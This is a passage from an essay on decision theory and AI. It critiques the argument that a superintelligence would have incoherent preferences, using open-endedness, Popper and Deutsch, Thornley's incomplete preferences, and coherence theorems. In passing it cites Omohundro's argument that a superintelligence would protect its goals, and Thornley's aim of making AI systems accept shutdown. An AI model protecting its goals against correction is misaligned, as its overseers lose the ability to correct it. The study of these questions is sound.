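- It could make its world model coherent, so that some inputs always come out likelier than others. He answers that no real agent can work out everything its beliefs imply. Adding probabilities about probabilities only postpones the point where the agent runs out of reasons.

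### Open-ended systems

To connect this with superintelligence, Villarreal relies on a Google DeepMind position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. These artifacts might be aircraft designs, research papers or game strategies.

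An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t uses a statistical model to predict the artifact at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

This means that whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever future artifact they consider, a still later one will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

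∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This means seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction of any given future one. For example, a system meets both conditions if the loss is always T − t. After three artifacts, the observer's loss is 7 for the tenth and 17 for the twentieth. After eight, the loss for the tenth falls to 2.

A television that shows random noise is learnable but does not stay novel. The observer gradually learns how the noise is distributed, and from then on later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next.

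Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but the system is open-ended for an engineering student.

Hughes and colleagues hold that any superintelligence must be open-ended, and Villarreal agrees. He writes that unless a superintelligence already knew every logical truth, it should be able to learn new ones, advance science and teach people what it had found. He adds that a system can make discoveries consistently only if its goals are functions with unknown inputs.

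The definition gives this step little support. It concerns what an observer can predict and doesn't mention the system's goals. It requires the observer to have a prediction for every future artifact, so an observer can find a system open-ended and still have expectations about it. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues come closer to Villarreal's view. They say, "somewhat imprecisely", that an open-ended system induces Knightian uncertainty in a learning observer. They also allow that a system could be its own observer, like a person who has one eureka moment after another. A superintelligence might then be unable to predict its own discoveries, but that would not imply that its preferences were incoherent.

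### The scientist and the premises

Villarreal's scientist works at the frontier of her field and can choose to search for alien life with an array of telescopes. The search might lead to an invasion, to peaceful first contact, or to a Nobel Prize and nothing else. She ranks these outcomes far apart. She knows of many arguments about how likely alien life is and what it would be like, but finds none of them better supported than the others. She searches anyway, partly for the thrill of discovery.

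According to Villarreal, she does not rank her preferences coherently, but her strategy is not dominated. She gives up only the time she could have spent on something else, which is no loss if she wants the search itself. He adds that discoverers are hard to exploit because they know things that others could otherwise use against them.

The argument has seven steps:

1. A superintelligence must be open-ended.
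2. To make discoveries consistently, an agent must have goals that are functions with unknown inputs, such as "search for alien life".
3. The possible results of such a function fall at widely different places on the agent's list of preferences.
4. The agent has no grounds for giving these results probabilities, or for reducing them to a single value in some other way.
5. So the function has no single place on the list, and the agent's preferences are incoherent.
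6. An agent can still choose such a function without following a dominated strategy.
7. So a superintelligence will have incoherent preferences, and the wish to avoid dominated strategies will not remove them.

The weakest points are the second step and the move from the fourth to the fifth.

### What function 3 puts in order

Several commenters had trouble with the essay's mathematics. One advised Villarreal to state each function's inputs and outputs in the usual notation with arrows and sets, and to use each letter for only one function. Villarreal replied that the arrows made even less sense to him and that he had already stated the inputs and outputs.

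Another commenter went through the model symbol by symbol. He first took Ψ to be the weights of a trained neural network, but Villarreal explained that it was the network's classified output. The commenter then pointed out that if Ψ is given, Ω₁ has nothing to estimate, because A is already known. Villarreal answered that one can feed Ω₁ any values of B to Z and get an expected value for A. This explains the phantom inputs, but it does not fully answer the commenter's question about which quantities vary and which stay fixed.

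Function 3 puzzled the same commenter, because he expected a preference ordering to rank states of the world independently of X, which is only the agent's evidence about them. Villarreal replied that people can rank only symbolic representations of those states, and that the uncertainty arises in making the representations.

Decision theory can accept that reply, since Savage's states are descriptions too. But function 3 ranks pairs of plans and inputs, so the same plan with three different inputs makes three different pairs, which can come first, fourth and tenth without contradiction. The plan seems to appear in several places only if one ignores the inputs and asks where it belongs on the list of pairs. In Savage's terms, the plan is an act and each pair corresponds to one of its outcomes. An act's outcomes are normally scattered across the list. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl leads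 to either the best or the worst outcome, and the cook can still rank that act against breaking the egg into the saucer.

Villarreal also claims, mistakenly, that functions with the same number of outputs are impossible to tell apart if their inputs are unknown. Suppose two plans depend on two unknown conditions. One succeeds only if both conditions hold, and the other succeeds if at least one does. The second plan succeeds whenever the first does and in two further cases, so an agent can prefer it without knowing the inputs or their probabilities.

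He could reply that the variables may change meaning before the agent acts, so that what the agent now counts as success turns out to be something else. But an agent that has thought of this possibility can add states for it, as Savage's cook did, so the reply works best against an agent that does not know what it has left out.

One commenter asked whether undecidability was the real issue. No general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop, so a sophisticated agent might never be able to rank all its options. Villarreal called this a related but distinct problem. Undecidability arises even when the program and its input are fully known, whereas his concern is unknown inputs. He also thought arguments from undecidability could be answered by appealing to bounded rationality, the study of how to reason with limited time and memory. He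 believed his own argument applies to agents with or without such limits.

That belief is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he responds to the idea of a coherent world model by arguing that no real agent can know everything its beliefs imply. An agent without that limit would not have this problem. AIXI, for example, has a complete ranking whichever prior it uses, even if the choice of prior is arbitrary.

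### The search with numbers

The alien example becomes easier to judge with some illustrative figures.

| What the search leads to | Utility | Probability | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful contact | +1000 | 0.01 | +10 |
| Invasion | −5000 | 0.001 | −5 |
| A prize and nothing more | +20 | 0.1 | +2 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | | 7 |

If other research is worth 5 and the probability of an invasion is 0.001, the scientist should search. If the probability is 0.002, the search is worth only 2, so she should do the other research. At 0.0014, the two options are equally good. In each case the search has exactly one place in her ranking, even though its outcomes range from −5000 to +1000, so varied consequences alone do not make her preferences incoherent.

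Villarreal would have a better case against the column of probabilities. The scientist has no records of past contacts from which to estimate whether the chance of an invasion is 0.001 or 0.002. If her evidence allows any probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the value of the search could be anywhere from 11.5 to −38, so the decision depends on a probability she does not know.

He is also right that simple averaging is arbitrary. If she gives the four outcomes in the table equal weight, the search is worth −995. But she could divide peaceful contact into six kinds, according to how the aliens make themselves known, each still worth +1000. If she gives the resulting nine outcomes equal weight, the search is worth about +113. It is now far better than the other research instead of far worse, only because she described the same possibilities in more detail.

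The list may also be incomplete. Suppose a result she has not imagined has a 1 per cent chance, and this is subtracted from the 0.889 in the last row. The search is then worth 17 instead of 7 if that result has a utility of +1000, and −3 if it has a utility of −1000. She cannot say which utility is closer to the truth, because she does not know what the result would be.

These are serious problems for working out what the scientist *should* do, but they do not show that her preferences are incoherent. Savage's theorem requires her choices to fit some probability function, but it does not require her to justify that function. If she picks 0.001 for no good reason and uses it consistently, she is as coherent as someone who estimated the probability from a century of data.

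She could also refuse to settle on a number. She might then have no preference between the search and the other research, without regarding them as equally good. That would violate completeness, so she would count as incoherent under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the search would then be unranked against the other research, whereas Villarreal claims it has several ranks at once. An agent that leaves some options unranked may behave quite differently from one whose preferences contradict each other.

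The example also falls short of Yudkowsky's request for an agent's behaviour under "a couple of different sense inputs". Villarreal describes a single choice, and many coherent utility functions fit a single choice. He anticipates this objection in a footnote, replying that what counts as one choice depends on how an observer divides up behaviour, and that the division is arbitrary. He sees no problem if the scientist's actions differ enough from those of agents with coherent goals. But a defender of expected utility could use the same arbitrariness to redescribe the outcomes so that the scientist looks coherent, as with the fruit trades in Bales's example.

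### Wanting the search itself

Villarreal says that the scientist may simply prefer searching, whatever comes of it. A utility function can represent this directly. Let v be the value she gives to searching for its own sake, and p the probability of an invasion. With the other figures as before, the search is worth

v + 12 − 5000p.

If v is 10 and p is 0.002, the search is worth 12, and she chooses it over the other research. If she cares enough about the search that v is above 43, she chooses it at any p up to 0.01, so neither she nor someone predicting her choice needs to know where in that range p lies.

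The scientist in the example has to care about the consequences, because otherwise they would not move the search to different places on her list. But she also has to disregard them, because otherwise she might lose something she values by making the choice. An intermediate v lets her do some of each, but the search then has a definite value for each p, so only p is left unsettled.

The 2024 posts contain a possible answer. If a designer gives an agent utility for everything it records as a search, the agent may point its telescope at a blank wall and log the hours. Villarreal would call this sign function collapse. The danger is realistic, but it comes from a poor description of the goal, as it does with the thermostat. A utility function over histories can assign high value to metal that bends because the room is warm and not to metal that someone has screwed into place. The thermostat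 shows that a designer can easily leave out something important, but not that every description must leave it out.

A commenter on *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* made a related objection, that signs have no fixed order. For example, some mathematicians treat a real number as a basic object, and others define it as a relation among rational numbers. Villarreal replied that these are two signs with the same name, and that knowing one does not automatically mean knowing the other. This may well be true, but a coherent agent needs only one description of its goal that gives the right ranking.

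Quantum gravity is a harder case because nobody can describe the theory they want, although physicists can describe a test for it. The theory must agree with the successful predictions of both general relativity and quantum mechanics and make correct new ones. An agent can give a high value to every history in which someone finds a theory that passes, as long as it can fix the test in advance. But a discovery may change the agent's view of what it should have been looking for, and the original test would then no longer express what it wants.

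### Discovery as a means

The second step of the argument requires discovery to be a goal in its own right. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that exploration and play could instead be means to some other final goal. Villarreal answered that his next post would show why exploration mattered to the argument.

In October 2024, Villarreal made the point again with a story about a wind-up automaton that has a plan for every situation it knows about. A goddess makes a living copy called Galatea, with the same knowledge, and the automaton tries to get rid of her. Galatea can defeat it only by inventing a means of control that neither of them knows. Villarreal thinks that she can do this because she can have "something new" as a goal, and that the automaton can't because its goals are specific outcomes.

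But the automaton has a second handicap, because it consists entirely of ready-made plans. An expected-utility maximiser does not have to be like that, and it can have a reason to seek information even if it places no value on knowledge for its own sake. The agent with the sensor in the earlier example cared only about finding the resource, but it would have given up as much as 3 units of utility to get the reading.

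A stronger counterexample is AlphaGo, the first open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues describe in the paper on which Villarreal relies. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It trained by playing against itself, and it produced strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Its objective throughout was to win at Go. By the definition that Villarreal borrows, a system can therefore be open-ended while pursuing one fixed goal other than discovery.

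Villarreal could answer that Go is a small world. The rules determine every possible position and who has won at the end, so AlphaGo never meets an outcome that its goal does not cover. Hughes and colleagues also stress how narrow AlphaGo is, and say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines ideas from different fields. AI systems have since made discoveries in less confined areas, including mathematics, but mathematicians can also say in advance what would count as a proof. AlphaGo is a counterexample to the claim that a system can produce novelty only if novelty is one of its final goals, but it does not settle whether a fixed goal could cover everything that a general scientist might find.

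Other parts of the paper are more favourable to Villarreal. Hughes and colleagues draw on work by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argued that a search for novelty can succeed where direct pursuit of a goal fails, because the steps that lead to a solution may not look like the solution. One example is POET, a system that trains a population of agents in environments that change along with them, and occasionally moves an agent from one environment to another. The agents eventually solved environments that direct optimisation could not. Hughes and colleagues add that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives, and that nobody yet knows how to steer one effectively towards an objective without ending its open-endedness.

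An expected-utility maximiser could respond to these findings by spending part of its time searching for novelty, because it expected this to serve its goal better in the long run. The findings therefore make Villarreal's second step more plausible as a forecast of what engineers will build, but they do not show that an open-ended system has to be built that way.

### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

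The fourth step, which denies the agent any probabilities, has a longer history in the philosophy of science. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued against theories that claim to predict the course of history. An article in Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by rational methods, and so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper thought the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made part of the discovery.

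The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and a follower of Popper, gives another example in Walker's podcast interview *Against Bayesianism*. Someone in 1900 who tried to forecast future energy production would have left out nuclear power, because radioactivity had only recently been discovered and nobody knew that it could supply energy. Even a forecaster who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly concluded that the world would soon need much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

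Popper's reasoning shows only that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it, which is less than Villarreal needs. People can still have good reason to expect a discovery, and some idea of what it would be worth. A chess player can be confident that the world champion will beat her even though she can't predict the moves. A company can compare two research programmes by their chances of producing a better battery without knowing how the battery would work.

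Deutsch makes the stronger claim that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events (quoted on the blog noah's notes). If that is right, the scientist's table contains no real probabilities. In Walker's interview, Deutsch allows that some probabilities follow from good explanations, such as the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He thinks the chance cannot be estimated for objects from the distant Oort cloud or from elsewhere in the galaxy. An alien invasion belongs in the second group, and would also depend on the aliens' knowledge.

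Deutsch may not be able to do without probabilities altogether. He accepts predictions of the orbit of Mars, even though people might one day learn how to move the planet and choose to do so, because this would take an extreme change in the human condition. That sounds very much like calling such a change improbable. Deutsch would say that he is only relying on the best available explanation, whose rivals have not survived criticism. But the best explanation for the lack of alien signals might be that there are no aliens within reach. If the scientist acted on that explanation alone, she would have no practical reason to search, however valuable a small chance of contact might be.

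Deutsch does not conclude from this that a discovering agent must be incoherent. He told Walker that he was not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory, except possibly over its ambiguity. He does object to Bayesian epistemology, the view that knowledge grows as people become more confident in true theories. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose between them, but cannot produce a new one. AIXI avoids the problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, which no real agent could do.

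Deutsch also doubts, for a different reason, that an advanced AI would keep a fixed goal. A chess engine searches for moves that lead to a win, and its designers improve it by narrowing the search. Deutsch thinks an artificial general intelligence could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, or to invent a new game. He regards objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinking being creates and keeps revising as it searches for understanding. In his view, nobody could prove from the program's initial state that it would never have a particular thought.

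Villarreal describes an agent whose preferences conflict at a single moment, while Deutsch describes one whose objectives change over time. Deutsch's agent could satisfy all the axioms at every moment and still switch to a different utility function after learning something. Omohundro argued that a superintelligence would not do this because it would want to protect its present goals. Deutsch's agent would not necessarily want to protect them, because it would regard its goals as guesses that might be wrong.

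## The view that a rational agent can leave some options unranked

If Villarreal's scientist cannot decide what the search for alien life is worth, she could leave it unranked against her other research. This would violate completeness and, according to the coherence argument, expose her to dominated strategies. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent with unranked options can avoid dominated strategies by keeping track of what it has turned down.

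### What the theorems cover

Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems to claim that an agent must either behave like an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none of them implies this.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to expected utility, and neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, so an agent with flawless probabilities could still be unable to rank two holidays.

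The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. It implies that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the proof requires a utility number for each result of each policy, and an agent has such numbers only if its preferences are already complete and transitive.

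Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it harmless to leave this condition unstated. Thornley replied a year later that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Other people objected to the wording of his title, because the cited theorems exist and have something to do with coherence. Thornley is still right on the substance, and the case for completeness has to rest on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses.

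Thornley hopes that developers could deliberately train AI systems to have incomplete preferences, as a way of making them allow people to shut them down. He does not predict that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences, and he allows that ordinary training may produce expected-utility maximisers for some other reason.

### Gaps and ties

Completeness can seem impossible to violate, because an agent that has to choose between X and Y will pick one, and if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y, it looks indifferent between them.

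Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other, and it has a preferential gap if it likes neither at least as much as the other. We can tell these apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

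No utility function can represent the second case. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have a higher utility than the album, so the agent would prefer the egg with a dollar. If their utilities differed, the agent would have preferred one to the other from the start.

Adding a large enough sum of money to one option would probably make most people prefer it. The definition does not require this, and an agent could have a gap that remains however much money is added.

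### From A to B to A-minus

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with the loss of a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and between A-minus and B.

The agent starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent accepts, since it does not prefer A to B. The person then offers A-minus for B, and the agent accepts again, since it does not prefer B to A-minus. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the beginning. Thornley takes this money pump from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

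The diner in Yudkowsky's pizza example wanted every trade he made, but the agent with the egg merely had no objection to its trades. It could therefore have refused either one without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes a general rule that such an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent can't choose A-minus after giving up A, so it keeps the album.

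Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences if it excluded B as worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

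The rule needs a correction for agents that learn. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a lottery ticket with a 90 per cent chance of $100. The ticket loses, and a collector offers $49 for it. Under the original rule, the agent must keep the worthless ticket, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. When a commenter raised such a case, Thornley restricted the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing since its earlier choice. That makes the rule too permissive for an agent that is always learning, because any new information, however trivial, would allow it to trade the album for A-minus. The commenter's own suggestion works better. The agent first follows its preferences, and uses the rule only to choose among options that they leave unranked. Under this version, it sells the ticket and keeps the album.

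The rule also depends only on what the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar. If it declines the first trade, it ends up with A when it could have had A-plus. Thornley uses this case against a different policy, trading only for something one strictly prefers. But his own rule, read literally, does not forbid declining the first trade either, because an agent that keeps A at the first offer has not yet turned anything down.

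An agent that knows its trades can deal with both cases by comparing whole plans. In the second case, its plans end in A, B or A-plus. It should discard the plan that ends in A, because the one that ends in A-plus is better, and it may follow either of the others. With finitely many plans and transitive preferences, there is always at least one plan that has no better alternative. Otherwise, the agent could keep switching to better plans until it returned to one it had left, and by transitivity that plan would be better than itself.

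### A concrete case

In the comments on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent to which the complete class theorem does not apply. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well point at a rock and say that the theorem does not apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent, however powerful, with the preferences described above. Yudkowsky was not satisfied and asked what such an agent does, so that he could see behaviour that was incoherent but not dominated.

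Yudkowsky had a point, because a list of preferences is not a description of behaviour. Another commenter came closer to what he wanted by describing an agent that owns apples and bananas. The agent prefers one bundle to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one, and it follows Thornley's rule. It might behave as follows.

| Situation | What the agent does |
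|---|---|
| It can have two apples or two bananas | Takes the bananas |
| It has just done so, and can swap the bananas for one apple | Refuses |
| It has made no earlier choice, and can have one apple or two bananas | Takes the apple |
| It can have one apple or two apples | Takes two apples |

No utility function over bundles of fruit fits these choices. Two bananas would have to be worth at least as much as two apples, and one apple at least as much as two bananas. One apple would then be worth at least as much as two apples, but the agent strictly prefers two. Yet in each of these situations, no available option would have given the agent more of one fruit without giving it less of the other. This is the kind of example Yudkowsky asked for, at least if the agent cares only about fruit and faces one situation at a time.

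Yudkowsky added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from it. The commenter answered that an agent that leaves an apple and a banana unranked need not refuse a banana plus $10,000. Such an agent may resemble a dealer who buys at one price, sells at a higher one, and makes no trade at prices in between.

### The pressure to fill the gaps

The fruit agent does less well if it has to choose a policy before it knows which situation it will face. Suppose a coin toss decides between the first situation and the third. The choices in the table give the agent an even chance of two bananas or one apple. Reversing both choices would give it an even chance of two bananas or two apples. The second policy offers the same chance of two bananas but replaces one apple with two, so an agent that satisfies independence must prefer it.

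*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) builds a general argument on this kind of improvement. Wentworth had earlier held that a market of utility maximisers could be impossible to exploit even if the market itself maximised no utility function. He changed his mind because the traders could sign contracts with each other.

One example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

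| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John would veto trading a mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni.

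John and David can both gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose that without John's veto, they would have anchovy instead of mushroom on 10 per cent of evenings, and that without David's, they would have pepperoni instead of anchovy on 20 per cent. They agree that John will drop his veto and that David will drop his if a coin lands heads. Each change then affects 10 per cent of evenings. They eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 10 per cent of evenings, which gives each of them 0.1 more units of utility.

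Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the preferences by treating the gaps as ties. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, which would be a problem for Thornley's plan to use incompleteness for safety.

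The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with it themselves. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also agree about which offers are likely to come, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. Some of the loss comes from the veto, which is only one way to handle a gap in preferences. But the coin toss with the fruit involves no veto, and a far-sighted agent would still avoid some combinations of choices there. I expect such an agent to behave more as though its preferences were complete, without having to acquire a preference between apples and bananas.

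Thornley's rule has a similar effect over time. An agent that has chosen A over B must afterwards act as if it preferred A to anything worse than B. Thornley concedes that an agent with a wide enough variety of past choices must act as if its preferences were complete, but an agent may take a very long time to build up that variety, or never do so. An agent that keeps discovering new kinds of options is the least likely to do so, because its past choices do not cover them.

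Some philosophers object to letting past choices affect what it is rational to choose now. Suppose two agents each hold two bananas and can swap them for one apple. If only one of them once turned down two apples, only that one has to refuse the swap, though both now face the same options. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. From this he derives a money pump in which incomplete preferences compel the agent to lose. Thornley answers that a forecaster needs a different premise, namely that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore their past choices. They have little reason to do so if remembering protects them from such losses, although remembering takes some memory and computation.

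Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness. If the case for completeness fails, his money pumps cannot show that an agent that leaves some options unranked must satisfy transitivity or independence.

### Utility functions over histories

The fruit agent looks incoherent only because the table describes its outcomes as bundles of fruit. If the descriptions also include the agent's earlier choices, the conflict disappears, because "one apple, after turning down two" can have a different utility from "one apple, with no earlier choice". A finer description also removes the conflict in Bales's example of the apple, banana and carrot.

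Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes this point about all behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives a history one unit for each step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes, until it first deviates, and nothing after that. An agent that follows the policy earns the highest possible total, so it maximises expected utility. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, and of the diner who keeps paying to cycle through the same options.

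If the outcomes are histories, every agent is coherent, so calling a superintelligence coherent predicts nothing about it. If the outcomes are narrower, such as who owns which fruit, coherence rules out some behaviour. But a forecaster then needs a reason to think the agent cares only about those outcomes, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not provide one. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he objects to the idea that mathematics alone shows that a superintelligence will be goal-directed.

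Yudkowsky replied that training gives a reason to expect coherence. Developers grade AI systems on results, and a system that wastes resources by going in circles will get lower grades, even if some strange utility function might fit that behaviour. The argument is sensible, but it is about how people train AI, and it favours coherence only over the outcomes that developers grade.

Katja Grace gave a different answer in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that making sense of behaviour after the fact does not show that it is coherent, because coherence also depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Thornley relies on a similar point. An agent that keeps paying to trade in a circle wastes money if it cares about the goods, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

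This gives "coherent" a useful meaning again, but only for someone who knows what the agent cares about. Bales suggests that forecasters might narrow down the possible utility functions by studying current training methods or by assuming that successful agents tend to have simple goals. He adds that they might then learn more from this knowledge than from the expected-utility model.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

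Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour. But he doubts that advanced AI will make itself immune to every money pump, because immunity is less valuable than it seems and has drawbacks.

An agent loses nothing through a money pump that nobody uses. To exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about them, want to take advantage, and have some of the mineral to trade. The AI could also make a losing sequence of choices through bad luck, but Bales thinks this justifies protection only against sequences that are likely to arise. Coherent preferences also don't protect the AI from fraud, threats, or a trader who knows more about the market, so someone determined to take advantage of it can use one of these instead.

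Perfect consistency takes effort that an agent could put into something else, such as learning to understand financial markets. And if the agent describes the world in enough detail, no real computer could decide exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

The last disadvantage Bales describes arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the first AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to get A in place of C, which its designer would consider a change for the worse. This is a problem only if the designer cares about what happens in the world regardless of which system brings it about.

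More intelligence may not help an agent satisfy the axioms either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying them than people do. This may be because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales does not measure these drawbacks, so his judgement that they outweigh the benefits is only plausible. He ends with a modest forecast that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, mostly in situations that it encounters often or where others are likely to exploit it. This pressure would be weakest when the AI discovers something unfamiliar.

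### Gaps and unknown inputs

Villarreal claims that an agent can pursue an option with no fixed place in its ranking and still avoid dominated strategies. Thornley supports this claim much better than the alien example does. Suppose the scientist has no preference between her other research and a search with the full array of telescopes, and a slightly larger grant for the research would not change that. If she trades the full array for the research, Thornley's rule stops her from later trading the research for half the array, so she avoids the loss without deciding what the search is worth.

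However, Thornley's guarantee assumes that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, and a discoverer often does not. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken A at once and saved two cents. When a commenter raised this case, Thornley replied that he had recently begun to doubt whether one can assume such foresight when predicting advanced AI.

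Complete preferences would not fully protect a discoverer either. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent gives up A because it expects to choose next between something slightly better than A and something slightly worse. The actual choice is between something slightly worse and something worse still, so the agent ends up with less than it could have had because its forecast was wrong. Not knowing future options also weakens Wentworth and Lorell's argument, because John and David could not set the odds in their contract without some idea of the offers to come.

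None of this shows that unknown inputs cause gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone can know every detail of the egg and the album and still be unable to rank them, while AIXI ranks every policy despite starting out knowing almost nothing about its environment. To get from unknown inputs to incomplete preferences, Villarreal would still have to show that an agent cannot, or should not, give a probability to something it has never thought of.

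## Whether an agent can have beliefs about things it has not conceived

Savage thought his theory suited only what he called "small worlds", such as the omelette decision, where a person can list everything relevant before she chooses. The cook who has never heard of bacteria has left something important out of her small world, and the theory gives her no way to notice. Economists and philosophers have since tried to extend the theory to people like her. They have studied how her beliefs should change when she discovers bacteria, and whether she could have allowed for such a discovery beforehand without being able to say what it would be.

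### Keeping the old odds

When an agent learns a fact with certainty, Bayesian updating removes the possibilities that conflict with it and redistributes their probability among the rest. The standard theory has no rule for adding a possibility when the agent discovers one it had not conceived.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed running Bayesian updating backwards. When an agent conceives of a new possibility, it lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, so the odds among them stay the same. One of their examples is Columbus, who set out for India and could not have counted a new continent among the possible results. Suppose one of his sailors gives reaching India a probability of 60 per cent, turning back 30 per cent and sinking 10 per cent. He then realises that there may be an unknown continent in the way, and gives this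 20 per cent. The three old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. Reaching India is still twice as likely as turning back and six times as likely as sinking.

In this model, a state specifies what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible results, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third result, there are nine. If it instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to. The two new states share the old state's probability.

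The rule follows from three assumptions about the agent's preferences. The agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. It ranks gambles over the old results as it did before, so a discovery never changes how much it wants the things it already knew about. If two options differ only in the old states, its preference between them does not change.

The rule does not determine the sailor's 20 per cent. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where a prior comes from either. A bigger limitation is that the sailor believes his list is complete until it grows, so he can respond to discoveries but cannot prepare for them.

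### The singer and the coin

The rule also gives wrong answers in some ordinary cases. The philosopher Anna Mahtani describes two in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*. In one, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that all ten-pence coins have a lion on the tails side. Then you learn that some have Stonehenge instead.

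The table gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in each case, as an illustration.

| Who is singing | Before | After | How the coin lands | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 | Tails, with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

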